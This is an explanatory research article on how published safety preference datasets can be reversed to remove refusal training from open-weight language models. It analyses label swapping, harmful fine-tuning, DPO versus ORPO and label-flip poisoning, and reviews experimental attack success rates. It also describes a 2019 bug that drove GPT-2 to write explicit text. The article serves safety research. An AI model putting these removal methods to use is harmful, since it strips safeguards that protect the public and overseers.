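# Reversing open safety preference data to remove safety training from language models

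## Safety training, the released datasets and how they can be turned around

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and other harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a group at Peking University have both published large collections of data for this kind of training, in which people compared harmful answers with safer ones, so that other researchers could build safer models. If someone uses these collections to train a model but treats the harmful answers as the good examples, the model learns to comply with requests it used to refuse. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. It is less clear how much the public data matter, because a person who wants a compliant model can also write the harmful examples themselves.

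### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that point it has no consistent habit of refusing requests. Safety training later teaches it to refuse or deflect harmful ones.

Much of safety training is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. If some of the requests are harmful and the good answers to them are polite refusals, the model learns to refuse in the same way that it learns a tone of voice or a habit of writing lists.

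Judging which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing a good one, so developers also train on preference pairs. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper, describes each pair as a prompt, two answers from a model, and a crowdworker's label for the more helpful or the more harmless answer. The label marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

One established method uses such pairs to train a second model, the preference model, which scores each answer. If the gap between two scores is Δ, people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer 1/(1 + e^−Δ) of the time, which is 50% for a gap of zero and about 88% for a gap of 2. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected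 one's, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. Neither method includes a definition of harm, so the labels alone determine which answer the training favours.

Everything the model learns in these stages is stored in its parameters, also called weights. A company that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights private and can inspect any training data that customers submit. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the same kinds of training on any data they like, without that inspection. The model's refusals also depend on the weights, so more training can change them.

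### What the released collections contain

Anthropic's preference data are called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two possible answers at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better answer. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful answer. The core set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness.

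The harmlessness labels originally marked the more harmful answer, and Anthropic reversed them to train its preference model. The labels are also rough. Anthropic's researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and when Anthropic's own staff relabelled a sample, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a companion release of 38,961 complete red-team conversations collected from 324 crowdworkers. Each record includes the transcript, the worker's short description of the plan and rating of its success from 0 to 4, an automatic harmlessness score, and the type and size of the model under attack. The records have no preference labels to swap because they contain no second answer for comparison. The quality is uneven. Workers considered themselves successful about 35% of the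 time, some reused a single template repeatedly, and the researchers doubted that the workers had the expertise to evaluate technical answers.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, built on that release. Its questions are the opening questions from red-team conversations, mainly Anthropic's, and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote several new answers to each. Annotators checked every question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 of these safety judgements covering 99,734 distinct pairs, since several people judged each pair. About 55% of the judgements are "unsafe".

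The annotators also ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, which gave 361,903 comparisons on each measure. The helpfulness rankings ignore harm, so a thorough answer to a question about making an illegal drug would rank as helpful, as Ji and colleagues point out, and also as extremely harmful. Some of the released rankings therefore favour compliance even unaltered. Bai and colleagues had found the same tension in their own data, where a preference model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other.

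Much of the same group followed with a larger set of prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Humans and an AI system labelled the data together. The biggest change from the Anthropic data is that language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts. They also wrote all of the answers.

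### Three ways to turn the data around

In a mild, invented example, a prompt asks how to read a flatmate's diary without her noticing. One answer declines and suggests talking to her instead. The other advises reading it while she is at work and putting it back exactly where it was. A safety dataset would mark the refusal as chosen and the advice as rejected.

An attacker, here anyone who sets out to remove a model's safety training, could swap the two labels. Preference training would then push the model towards the advice and away from the refusal. This is reverse preference training, and it uses the whole published pair.

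The attacker could instead discard the refusal and keep the question and the advice. Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs is known as harmful fine-tuning. The model is trained to imitate compliant answers to harmful requests, with no examples of what to avoid.

The third possibility is to keep only the question about the diary and get a new answer, either by writing it or by having another model write it. This uses neither the published answers nor the human judgements about them.

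The swap is less tidy with real data than in the diary example. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the answers that HH-RLHF marks as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5% the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were themselves harmful, and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Only one of the paper's authors read each answer, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, swapping labels in HH-RLHF will often set a harmful answer against a slightly less harmful one, or against gibberish.

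The labels are still informative. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older base models on the full dataset, and these refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe test prompts, while versions trained on the helpfulness half alone refused at most 1.4%. Some of the refusals counted were probably confusion, because the method looked for phrases like "I'm sorry" and the trained models had also learned to apologise for not understanding the question. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF label each answer as safe or unsafe separately from the ranking, so swapping labels in one dataset may not have the same effect as in another.

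Released data are safety, refusal or red-team data that their makers have published. Attacker-made data are training data that the person removing the safety training writes or generates. Many datasets combine the two, because attackers often add their own answers to published questions. BeaverTails was made for the opposite purpose, but it also combined sources, taking its questions from earlier releases and its answers from a model that anyone could run. When an experiment uses "new" harmful data, it is worth checking whether the questions are new as well.

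### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult, and whatever makes that decision is called the judge. The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts every response without one as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled answers, large language models given written criteria, and people.

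The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack method scored 96.0% when the judge matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers against a rubric. Many of the supposed successes did little more than repeat the request, so they contained no refusal but were useless.

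Automatic judges trained to spot harmful content also disagree widely. When Ji and colleagues compared moderation tools on labelled question-answer pairs in 2024, OpenAI's tool caught 5% of the unsafe pairs and Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. People disagree as well. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the red-team conversations and rate how well each attack had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to a yes or no.

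In the BeaverTails work, Ji and colleagues put 140 harmful requests to four models and had people, GPT-4 and their own classifier judge the answers. The judges disagreed most about the models with the weakest safety training. A model that has just lost its safety training probably belongs in that group, so the measurement may be least reliable for the models these experiments produce.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the test draws on, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If two papers differ on any of these, they are estimating different probabilities and their success rates are not comparable. The number of attempts matters as well. If a model complies with a given request 5% of the time, a test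 that asks once will record a success in 5% of cases, while a test that asks twenty times and counts any success will record one in about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Chouldechova and colleagues analyze only attacks made through prompts and note that attacks through fine-tuning need a different setup. The points about judges, test requests and repeated attempts still seem to apply to fine-tuning, but two other factors also matter. One is the rate before training, because a model that already answered 40% of the requests had less safety to lose. The other is any overlap between the training questions and the test questions. A jump from 5% to 90% within one paper, under one judge, is good evidence that the training did something, but a rate of 90% in one paper and 70% in another is very little evidence of which method is stronger.

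### The counterfactual question

Demonstrating that a swapped version of HH-RLHF removes a model's refusals would not by itself show that publishing the dataset made attackers more capable. That depends on what they could have done if the dataset had never been published.

Publishing the data arguably helps attackers. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers alone at $60,000 or more, and the full cost, with engineering and computing, at least ten times higher. One reason they gave for releasing the data was that few others could afford to collect them. An attacker without that money also gets thousands of harmful requests written by people, along with judgements about which answers were worse.

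Those figures, however, date from 2022 and are the price of an entire research collection. By 2024, language models were writing most of the questions and all of the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. An attacker also doesn't need most of what makes such a collection expensive. Careful coverage of 19 categories of harm matters for building a moderation tool, but it may matter much less to someone who only wants the refusals to stop. If a few home-made examples are enough, using a released dataset saves the attacker little.

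The answers in these datasets also probably contain little that a newer model hasn't already learned. Small open models wrote the answers in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the assistants in Anthropic's conversations date from 2022. Any dangerous information a current model can provide comes mostly from its pre-training, and training on reversed safety data would mainly make the model more likely to give that information.

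An attacker could also start from a pre-trained model, which some developers publish before any safety training. The Peking University group started from such versions of Meta's Llama models and trained them to follow instructions. An attacker who did the same would have no refusals to remove, though the result might be a worse assistant than the developer's finished chat model. For the finished model, the most informative experiment would train one copy on released data and an identical copy on an equal amount of attacker-made data, with both new questions and new answers. The same judge would grade both copies.

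## What swapping the preference labels does in theory

Preference training has a simple mathematical form, so we can derive what swapping every label should do. In the ideal case, the swap cancels the safety training and restores the model the developer had before it. Real training can fall well short of this. With DPO, the gradient can shrink to a small fraction of its original size while the model is still far more likely to refuse than to give the harmful answer.

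### The preference model and the DPO loss

The formula that preference models use to predict people's choices from the gap between two scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it is

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y, usually called its reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The developer wants a model whose answers earn high rewards but which stays close to a fixed reference model, π_ref. The standard objective is therefore the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

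This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Ideal training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales.

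Rafailov and colleagues then solved the equation for r, which gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. That leaves the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(m), where m = β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

The chosen answer is y_w ("winner") and the rejected one is y_l ("loser"). The margin m is β times the increase in the log-probability of y_w relative to y_l since training began. The loss shrinks as the margin grows.

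### Why a full swap cancels the safety training

If people preferred y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, the swapped labels favour y₁ with probability 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂). This equals σ(r₂ − r₁), the probability the Bradley-Terry model would give if every reward had the opposite sign. The reward that best fits the swapped data is therefore −r.

Now suppose that safety training turned a starting model p into a model proportional to p · exp(r/β). The attacker uses this safety-trained model as the reference and trains on the swapped data with the same β. The ideal result is proportional to

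p · exp(r/β) · exp(−r/β) = p

For example, suppose p refuses a certain request 10% of the time, β is 0.1, and refusals get a reward 0.5 higher than compliant answers. Safety training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^5, or about 148, which raises the refusal rate to 94%. Training on the swapped labels then divides the odds by the same factor, which returns the rate to 10%.

Reversal in this sense undoes safety training but does not by itself create malice. The model becomes as willing to help with a harmful request as it was before safety training. If the attacker uses a smaller β than the developer did, the second factor is stronger than the first, so in theory the model can end up more compliant than it was before safety training. Halving β in the example would lower the refusal rate to about 0.07%, well below its starting value.

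The attacker also doesn't have the developer's reward r, only a reward r′ implied by published data. The ideal result is then proportional to p · exp((r − r′)/β), so the difference between the two rewards remains. This could help the attacker if r combined helpfulness with harmlessness and r′ captures only the harmlessness part, because the swap would leave the helpfulness training in place. But r′ will be a poor match if the labels are as rough as those in HH-RLHF.

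The exact result assumes that the data show what share of people prefer each answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets have a single rater or release only the majority's choice. If training treats a single label as a unanimous preference, the ideal ratio between the two answers' probabilities is infinite. Training then has no finite optimum, and the outcome depends on when it stops.

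### Why DPO can stall while the refusal is ahead

Training changes the parameters in small steps whose size depends on the gradient of the loss. In DPO, each pair pushes the model toward making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with a strength of β · σ(−m), where m is the margin. The factor σ(−m), called the gradient weight, starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the margin grows.

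Suppose a safety-trained model gives a refusal a natural log-probability of −20 and one harmful answer a natural log-probability of −200. Whole answers always have tiny probabilities because every word has to match. Reverse preference training marks the harmful answer as chosen. With β = 0.1, the numbers change as follows.

| Gain of the harmful answer on the refusal | Margin | Gradient weight | Loss | Refusal's remaining lead |
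|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 180 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 170 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 140 |
| 180 | 18 | 0.000000015 | 0.000000015 | 0 |

Once the relative gap has moved by 40, the loss is nearly zero and the gradient weight is less than a twentieth of its initial value. Yet the refusal still leads by 140, which makes it about 10^61 times as probable as the harmful answer. The loss can be this small because it measures how far the gap has moved from its value under the reference model.

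Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, if the rejected answer's log-probability starts c higher than the chosen answer's, the chosen answer becomes at least as likely only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). In the example, βc is 18, which gives the value in the last row.

They also trained three older models on HH-RLHF with the labels in their normal direction. In the run they describe in most detail, on Pythia 2.8B, loss on held-out data was lowest when DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked against the labels. A safety-trained model also starts out ranking reversed pairs against the labels, because it favours the answer now marked as rejected.

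The example does not prove that reversed DPO leaves a model safe. It follows one harmful answer, but a model can comply in many ways, and the combined probability of those answers may exceed that of the refusals long before any single answer's does. Long answers also have lower log-probabilities than short ones for reasons unrelated to safety. All the pairs update the same parameters, so small pushes away from the usual opening of a refusal may add up over many prompts. DPO can also lower the probability of both answers in a pair and shift it to answers outside the data, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025).

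### Imitation and ORPO

Harmful fine-tuning has no reference model to measure progress against. Its loss for a single answer is −log π(y|x), which starts at 200 for the harmful answer in the example. If that answer's log-probability rises by 40, the loss is still 160. The loss keeps pushing the answer's probability up until the answer is likely.

However, imitation does not directly penalize the refusal. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model to imitate only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and found that the rejected answers became more probable too. This may be because both answers in an HH-RLHF pair reply to the same conversation and often have a similar style. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first words onward, so learning one may do more to make the other less probable.

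Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues introduced, combines imitation with a comparison:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, where L_OR = −log σ(log[odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)])

L_SFT is the imitation loss on the chosen answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities (a token is a word or piece of a word). Using the mean avoids penalizing long answers for their length.

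In the same example, suppose the refusal is 20 tokens long and the harmful answer 100. Their average log-probabilities are then −1 and −2, which are much closer than the totals of −20 and −200. The gradient weight of ORPO's comparison term, 1/(1 + odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)), starts at about 0.79. If the harmful answer's total log-probability rises by 40 while the refusal's stays the same, the weight is still about 0.70, compared with 0.018 for DPO. It falls below 0.5 only once the harmful answer has the higher odds, because ORPO compares the answers' current odds and ignores how much they have changed since training began.

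By this reasoning, ORPO should work better than DPO for an attacker with reversed pairs. This fits *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that ORPO was the most effective of six methods at removing safety training.

### When only some labels are flipped

Someone who trains their own copy of a model can swap every label, whereas an attacker using label-flip poisoning tampers with data that someone else will train on and probably has to leave most of the labels alone.

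Suppose 90% of people would prefer the safe answer in a certain kind of pair, and the attacker flips a random quarter of the labels. The share of labels favouring the safe answer becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the safe and unsafe answers shrinks from log 9, about 2.2, to log(7/3), about 0.85.

The effect on the ideal model is larger than this suggests, because β magnifies it. Chen and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share who prefer the chosen answer. With β = 0.1, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces that multiplier from about 3.5 billion to about 4,800. Flipping half the labels at random would reduce it to one, so training would favour neither answer. The preference would reverse only if more than half were flipped. Ordinary labelling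 errors weaken the reward in the same way.

An attacker could do better by choosing which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyzed this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for log-linear models, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing constant. They proved that flipping one label shifts the DPO gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current weights.

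A pair with its original label pushes the parameters in one direction with weight σ(−m), and flipping the label makes it push in the opposite direction with weight σ(m). These weights add up to one, so flipping the label always changes the push by β times the difference between the two answers' features. For instance, if a pair's weight has fallen to 0.018, flipping its label produces an opposing push with weight 0.982.

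Each flip contributes a fixed amount, so the effects of several flips add up. Yang and colleagues use this to calculate the minimum number of flips needed to reach a given target. That number rises as β gets smaller, because each flip then has a weaker effect. The result does not hold exactly for a large language model whose parameters are all being trained, because its features also change during training. Yang and colleagues show that the shift from each flip then generally depends on the current parameters.

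### The elasticity argument

The cancellation argument applies to data that reverse the original reward. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour under almost any further training, because it learned that behaviour from much more data. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when someone tries to change it. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly to its pre-trained behaviour when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more fine-tuning it has had.

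Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next token a probability of P, an efficient code needs −log₂ P bits to store that token, so a token predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one predicted with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so they ask which of its datasets it compresses less well after training on new data.

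The theory relies on several simplifying assumptions. Text consists of zeros and ones, and the possible answers in a dataset form a branching tree. A model captures the tree only down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size. The datasets don't overlap, and their combined tree is an average of the individual trees, weighted by dataset size. The probabilities at the ends of the branches follow the same Pareto distribution in every dataset, so a few answers have much of the total probability.

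Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data were 100,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little new data would change the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

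The theorem supports the claim less strongly than it may appear to. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while real developers train in sequence, and the most recent data may have an influence out of proportion to their size. The paper also seems inconsistent about the sign. It defines the normalized rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it interprets a higher value as worse. If so, the factor of k is unaffected, but the conclusion that new data damage the alignment depends mainly on the experiments. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation.

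### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, one of them the safe part of BeaverTails, and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later ones'. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one model on the safety data, and the largest was about 0.1. The two directions also used different texts as targets. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pre-trained behaviour.

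The rebound experiments are closer to an attack. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. The decline was steep initially, then levelled off. In further tests, both the initial drop and the levelling off were more pronounced in larger models and those with more pre-training.

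This supports the idea that a small amount of data can undo a larger amount of safety training, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Unsafe examples teach a model to be unsafe, so the model would behave much the same whether it was learning the new data or returning to its pre-trained state. Its behavior would also level off once it had learned most of what the new examples contain.

Later work confirms the quick return but suggests a different mechanism. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) trained pre-trained models on safe answers to BeaverTails questions and then on the dataset's unsafe answers. Safety fell rapidly to its original level however long the safe training had lasted. The same happened in the opposite direction, when models were given harmful habits and then trained on benign answers. This symmetry fits the derivation above, in which reversal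 restores an earlier state and has no special tendency towards harm.

Huang and colleagues' explanation does not include the size of the pre-training data. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of what the model currently produces and raises the probability of what is in the data. If nearly all of a model's answers are safe and closely resemble one another, fine-tuning mostly lowers the probability of safe answers. Huang and colleagues call this the rebound force and predict that it will be stronger when the safe answers are more uniform. In their tests, models that had learned a single stock refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals. They describe this result as consistent with the theory, since they could not measure the force directly in a large model. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet DPO.

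Huang and colleagues also found that reversal doesn't fully restore the original model. They took Gemma-2-2B models whose measured safety had fallen back to its original level and measured how probable the earlier safe answers were. In one set of runs, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 before any safety training and −1.04 after the longest safety training and its reversal. Longer safety training left the safe answers more probable after reversal, which a pull towards the pre-trained model doesn't explain on its own. So a reversed model can behave like the original on a safety test and still differ from it.

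In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a pull back towards the pre-trained model by comparing fine-tuned chat models with their pre-trained versions. They fine-tuned on harmless data, sorted by how strongly each example would change the model. Models trained on the strongest examples ended up closer to their pre-trained versions than models trained on moderate ones, with a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18 for a Qwen model and 0.51 against 0.68 for a Llama model. The researchers also checked whether the strongest examples pushed the parameters back towards their pre-trained values, but found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the final layer.

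Ji and colleagues tested reverse preference training. They fine-tuned models on positive examples, then applied DPO with negative text marked as chosen and positive text as rejected, and saw the same steep decline followed by levelling off. But they report those results only for film reviews, where the models learned to write in a positive or negative tone. A pre-trained model can already write both kinds of review, and there were no refusals to overcome.

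## Experiments that train on reversed preference pairs

In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a language model's preference training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the incident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, among the lessons of a project that trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a positive tone. The model had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Raters chose between continuations. The researchers trained a reward model, also called a preference model, on these choices and then used it to train GPT-2, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty to keep the output close to natural language.

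A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, probably because the reward included a penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model would have gained by drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked as intended. GPT-2 kept writing fluent text while training pushed it towards whatever the raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

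Normal training aims for a model proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the bug changed the target to π_ref · exp(−r/β). GPT-2 had no safety training to cancel, so the reversed reward moved it well past its starting point. The task was about tone, but explicit text received the lowest ratings under the rating instructions, so the model learned to write explicit text and not just gloomy prose.

This was a single unplanned run that used reinforcement learning on text the model had just written, and the model had never learned to refuse anything. Later experiments used fixed pairs and models with safety training, with much more mixed results.

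### Reversed DPO on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2

Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, applied reversed DPO to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of two open-weight chat models, Llama-2-Chat and Baichuan2-Chat. They took 50 harmful requests, each with 50 compliant answers, from a 2023 red-teaming competition. They used these answers as the chosen responses, and each model's own replies to the same requests before training, mostly refusals, as the rejected ones.

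ChatGPT judged the results and counted an answer as a success only if it had real content. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness in conversation, scored out of ten.

| Model | AdvBench before | AdvBench after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.77% | 0.77% | 6.70 | 6.41 |
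| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 1.92% | 9.42% | 6.97 | 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 3.65% | 80.38% | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 4.04% | 58.85% | 6.68 | 2.96 |

The smaller Llama model hardly changed. It refused all 50 of the competition's requests, although it had answered 4% of them before training. Those requests overlapped with its training data, so a failure to generalize to new questions does not explain the result. The harmful answers do not explain it either, because training the same model simply to imitate them raised its AdvBench rate to 97.88%.

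The larger Llama model became less useful but not reliably compliant. Its success rate rose a little on AdvBench but fell on two other sets of harmful questions, from 38.71% to 24.87% and from 28.84% to 8.72%. Its MT-Bench score of 1.77 suggests that it could no longer hold a normal conversation. Yi and colleagues report that reversed DPO often made the more resistant models give invalid responses. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases might have counted many of those responses as successes.

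The larger Baichuan model also lost much of its helpfulness, but reversed DPO may not be the main cause. Every other kind of fine-tuning that Yi and colleagues tried on it also lowered its MT-Bench score, to between 3.60 and 4.19.

The same paper provides a rough check on the idea that reversal restores the model from before safety training. The pre-trained Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, answered 38.07% of the AdvBench requests, and many of its failures were muddled attempts rather than refusals. If reversal had fully cancelled the safety training, Llama-2-Chat 7B should have answered roughly 38% or more, but it stayed at 0.77%.

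### Does the choice of β explain the difference?

Yi and colleagues suggest that reversed DPO failed on Llama because the suitable value of β was larger for the Llama models, which kept them closer to the reference model. The theory supports the direction of this argument, because a smaller β lets training push for longer. In the earlier worked example, DPO's gradient weight fell to 0.018 after the harmful answer had gained 40 on the refusal. If β were ten times smaller, the gain would have to reach 400 before the weight fell that far. The results also fit the argument. Baichuan2-Chat 7B had the smallest β and the highest success rate, Baichuan2-Chat 13B had the second-smallest β and the second-highest rate, and the two Llama models had the largest β and the lowest rates.

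But Yi and colleagues chose β for each model after trying several values, so a large β for Llama may only mean that smaller values worked even less well or damaged the model more. This doesn't explain why Llama could not benefit from a smaller β. They also trained the smaller Llama model in smaller steps than the other three, which could account for some of its stability.

The starting probability of the harmful answers may also matter. Yi and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on them, which is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. A low perplexity means the model already considers the text fairly likely. Baichuan2-Chat 7B had a much lower perplexity than the other three models, so the refusal's initial lead over the harmful answer was probably smaller, and DPO had to shift the probabilities less before the gradient faded. This cannot be the whole explanation,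 because Baichuan2-Chat 13B did not have the low perplexity and still reached 58.85%.

The larger Llama model may have collapsed because DPO tends to shift probability to answers outside the data, which could easily be incoherent. *Rethinking DPO* attributes DPO's problems to the rejected answer's dominant influence on the loss.

Yi and colleagues also looked at which layers had the largest gradients when the models processed the harmful answers. These were Llama's early transformer layers and Baichuan's embedding layer, which converts words into numbers. They suggest that Baichuan's safety training worked more on individual words and was therefore easier to undo. This is a guess based on two model families, and they present it as a subject for further study.

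### Six methods on four newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2023. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a broader comparison using the 2024 chat models Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They built 390 triplets, each with a harmful question, an answer that complies and an answer that declines. The triplets cover 13 categories, such as fraud, malware and legal advice, with 30 in each. The questions came from an earlier published collection. ChatGPT wrote the compliant answers, and the researchers checked them by hand.

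Four of the six methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning and used only the compliant answers. The other two, DPO and ORPO, used the complete triplets with the compliant answer marked as chosen. All six left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, which is a small set of added parameters. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to update all of each model's parameters.

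They tested every model on 1,900 harmful questions from four benchmarks, after removing questions that resembled the training data. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and the unsafety score is the share of answers judged unsafe. The judges agreed with human labels on 84% of the 200 answers that people also labelled. The table shows the scores for LoRA, the most effective of the four adapter-based imitation methods on average, alongside the other main results.

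| Model | Before training | Imitation (LoRA) | Imitation (all parameters) | Reversed DPO | Reversed ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

ORPO has the highest mean only because of Gemma 2. On the other three models, the means are 0.74 for ORPO, 0.76 for LoRA and 0.78 for imitation with all parameters. On those models, an attacker could have discarded the refusals in the triplets and done as well or slightly better.

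Gemma 2 was much harder to change. It began with an unsafety score of 0.02, and none of the adapter-based imitation methods raised it above 0.11. Reversed DPO raised it to 0.23 and ORPO to 0.80, so training directly against the refusals seems to have made a large difference. Imitation reached 0.51 when all parameters were trained, so it was ineffective only when limited to a small adapter. ORPO with an adapter still scored higher than imitation with all parameters, which suggests that the objective mattered more than the number of parameters trained.

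DPO raised unsafety on every model but by much less than ORPO, as the theory predicts. The comparison is less certain because Zhang and colleagues mostly used the default settings of standard software, and Yi and colleagues' results suggest that DPO is sensitive to its settings. Zhang and colleagues also trained in larger steps for the adapter-based imitation methods than for DPO and ORPO, so the comparison between DPO and ORPO is more reliable than the one between DPO and imitation.

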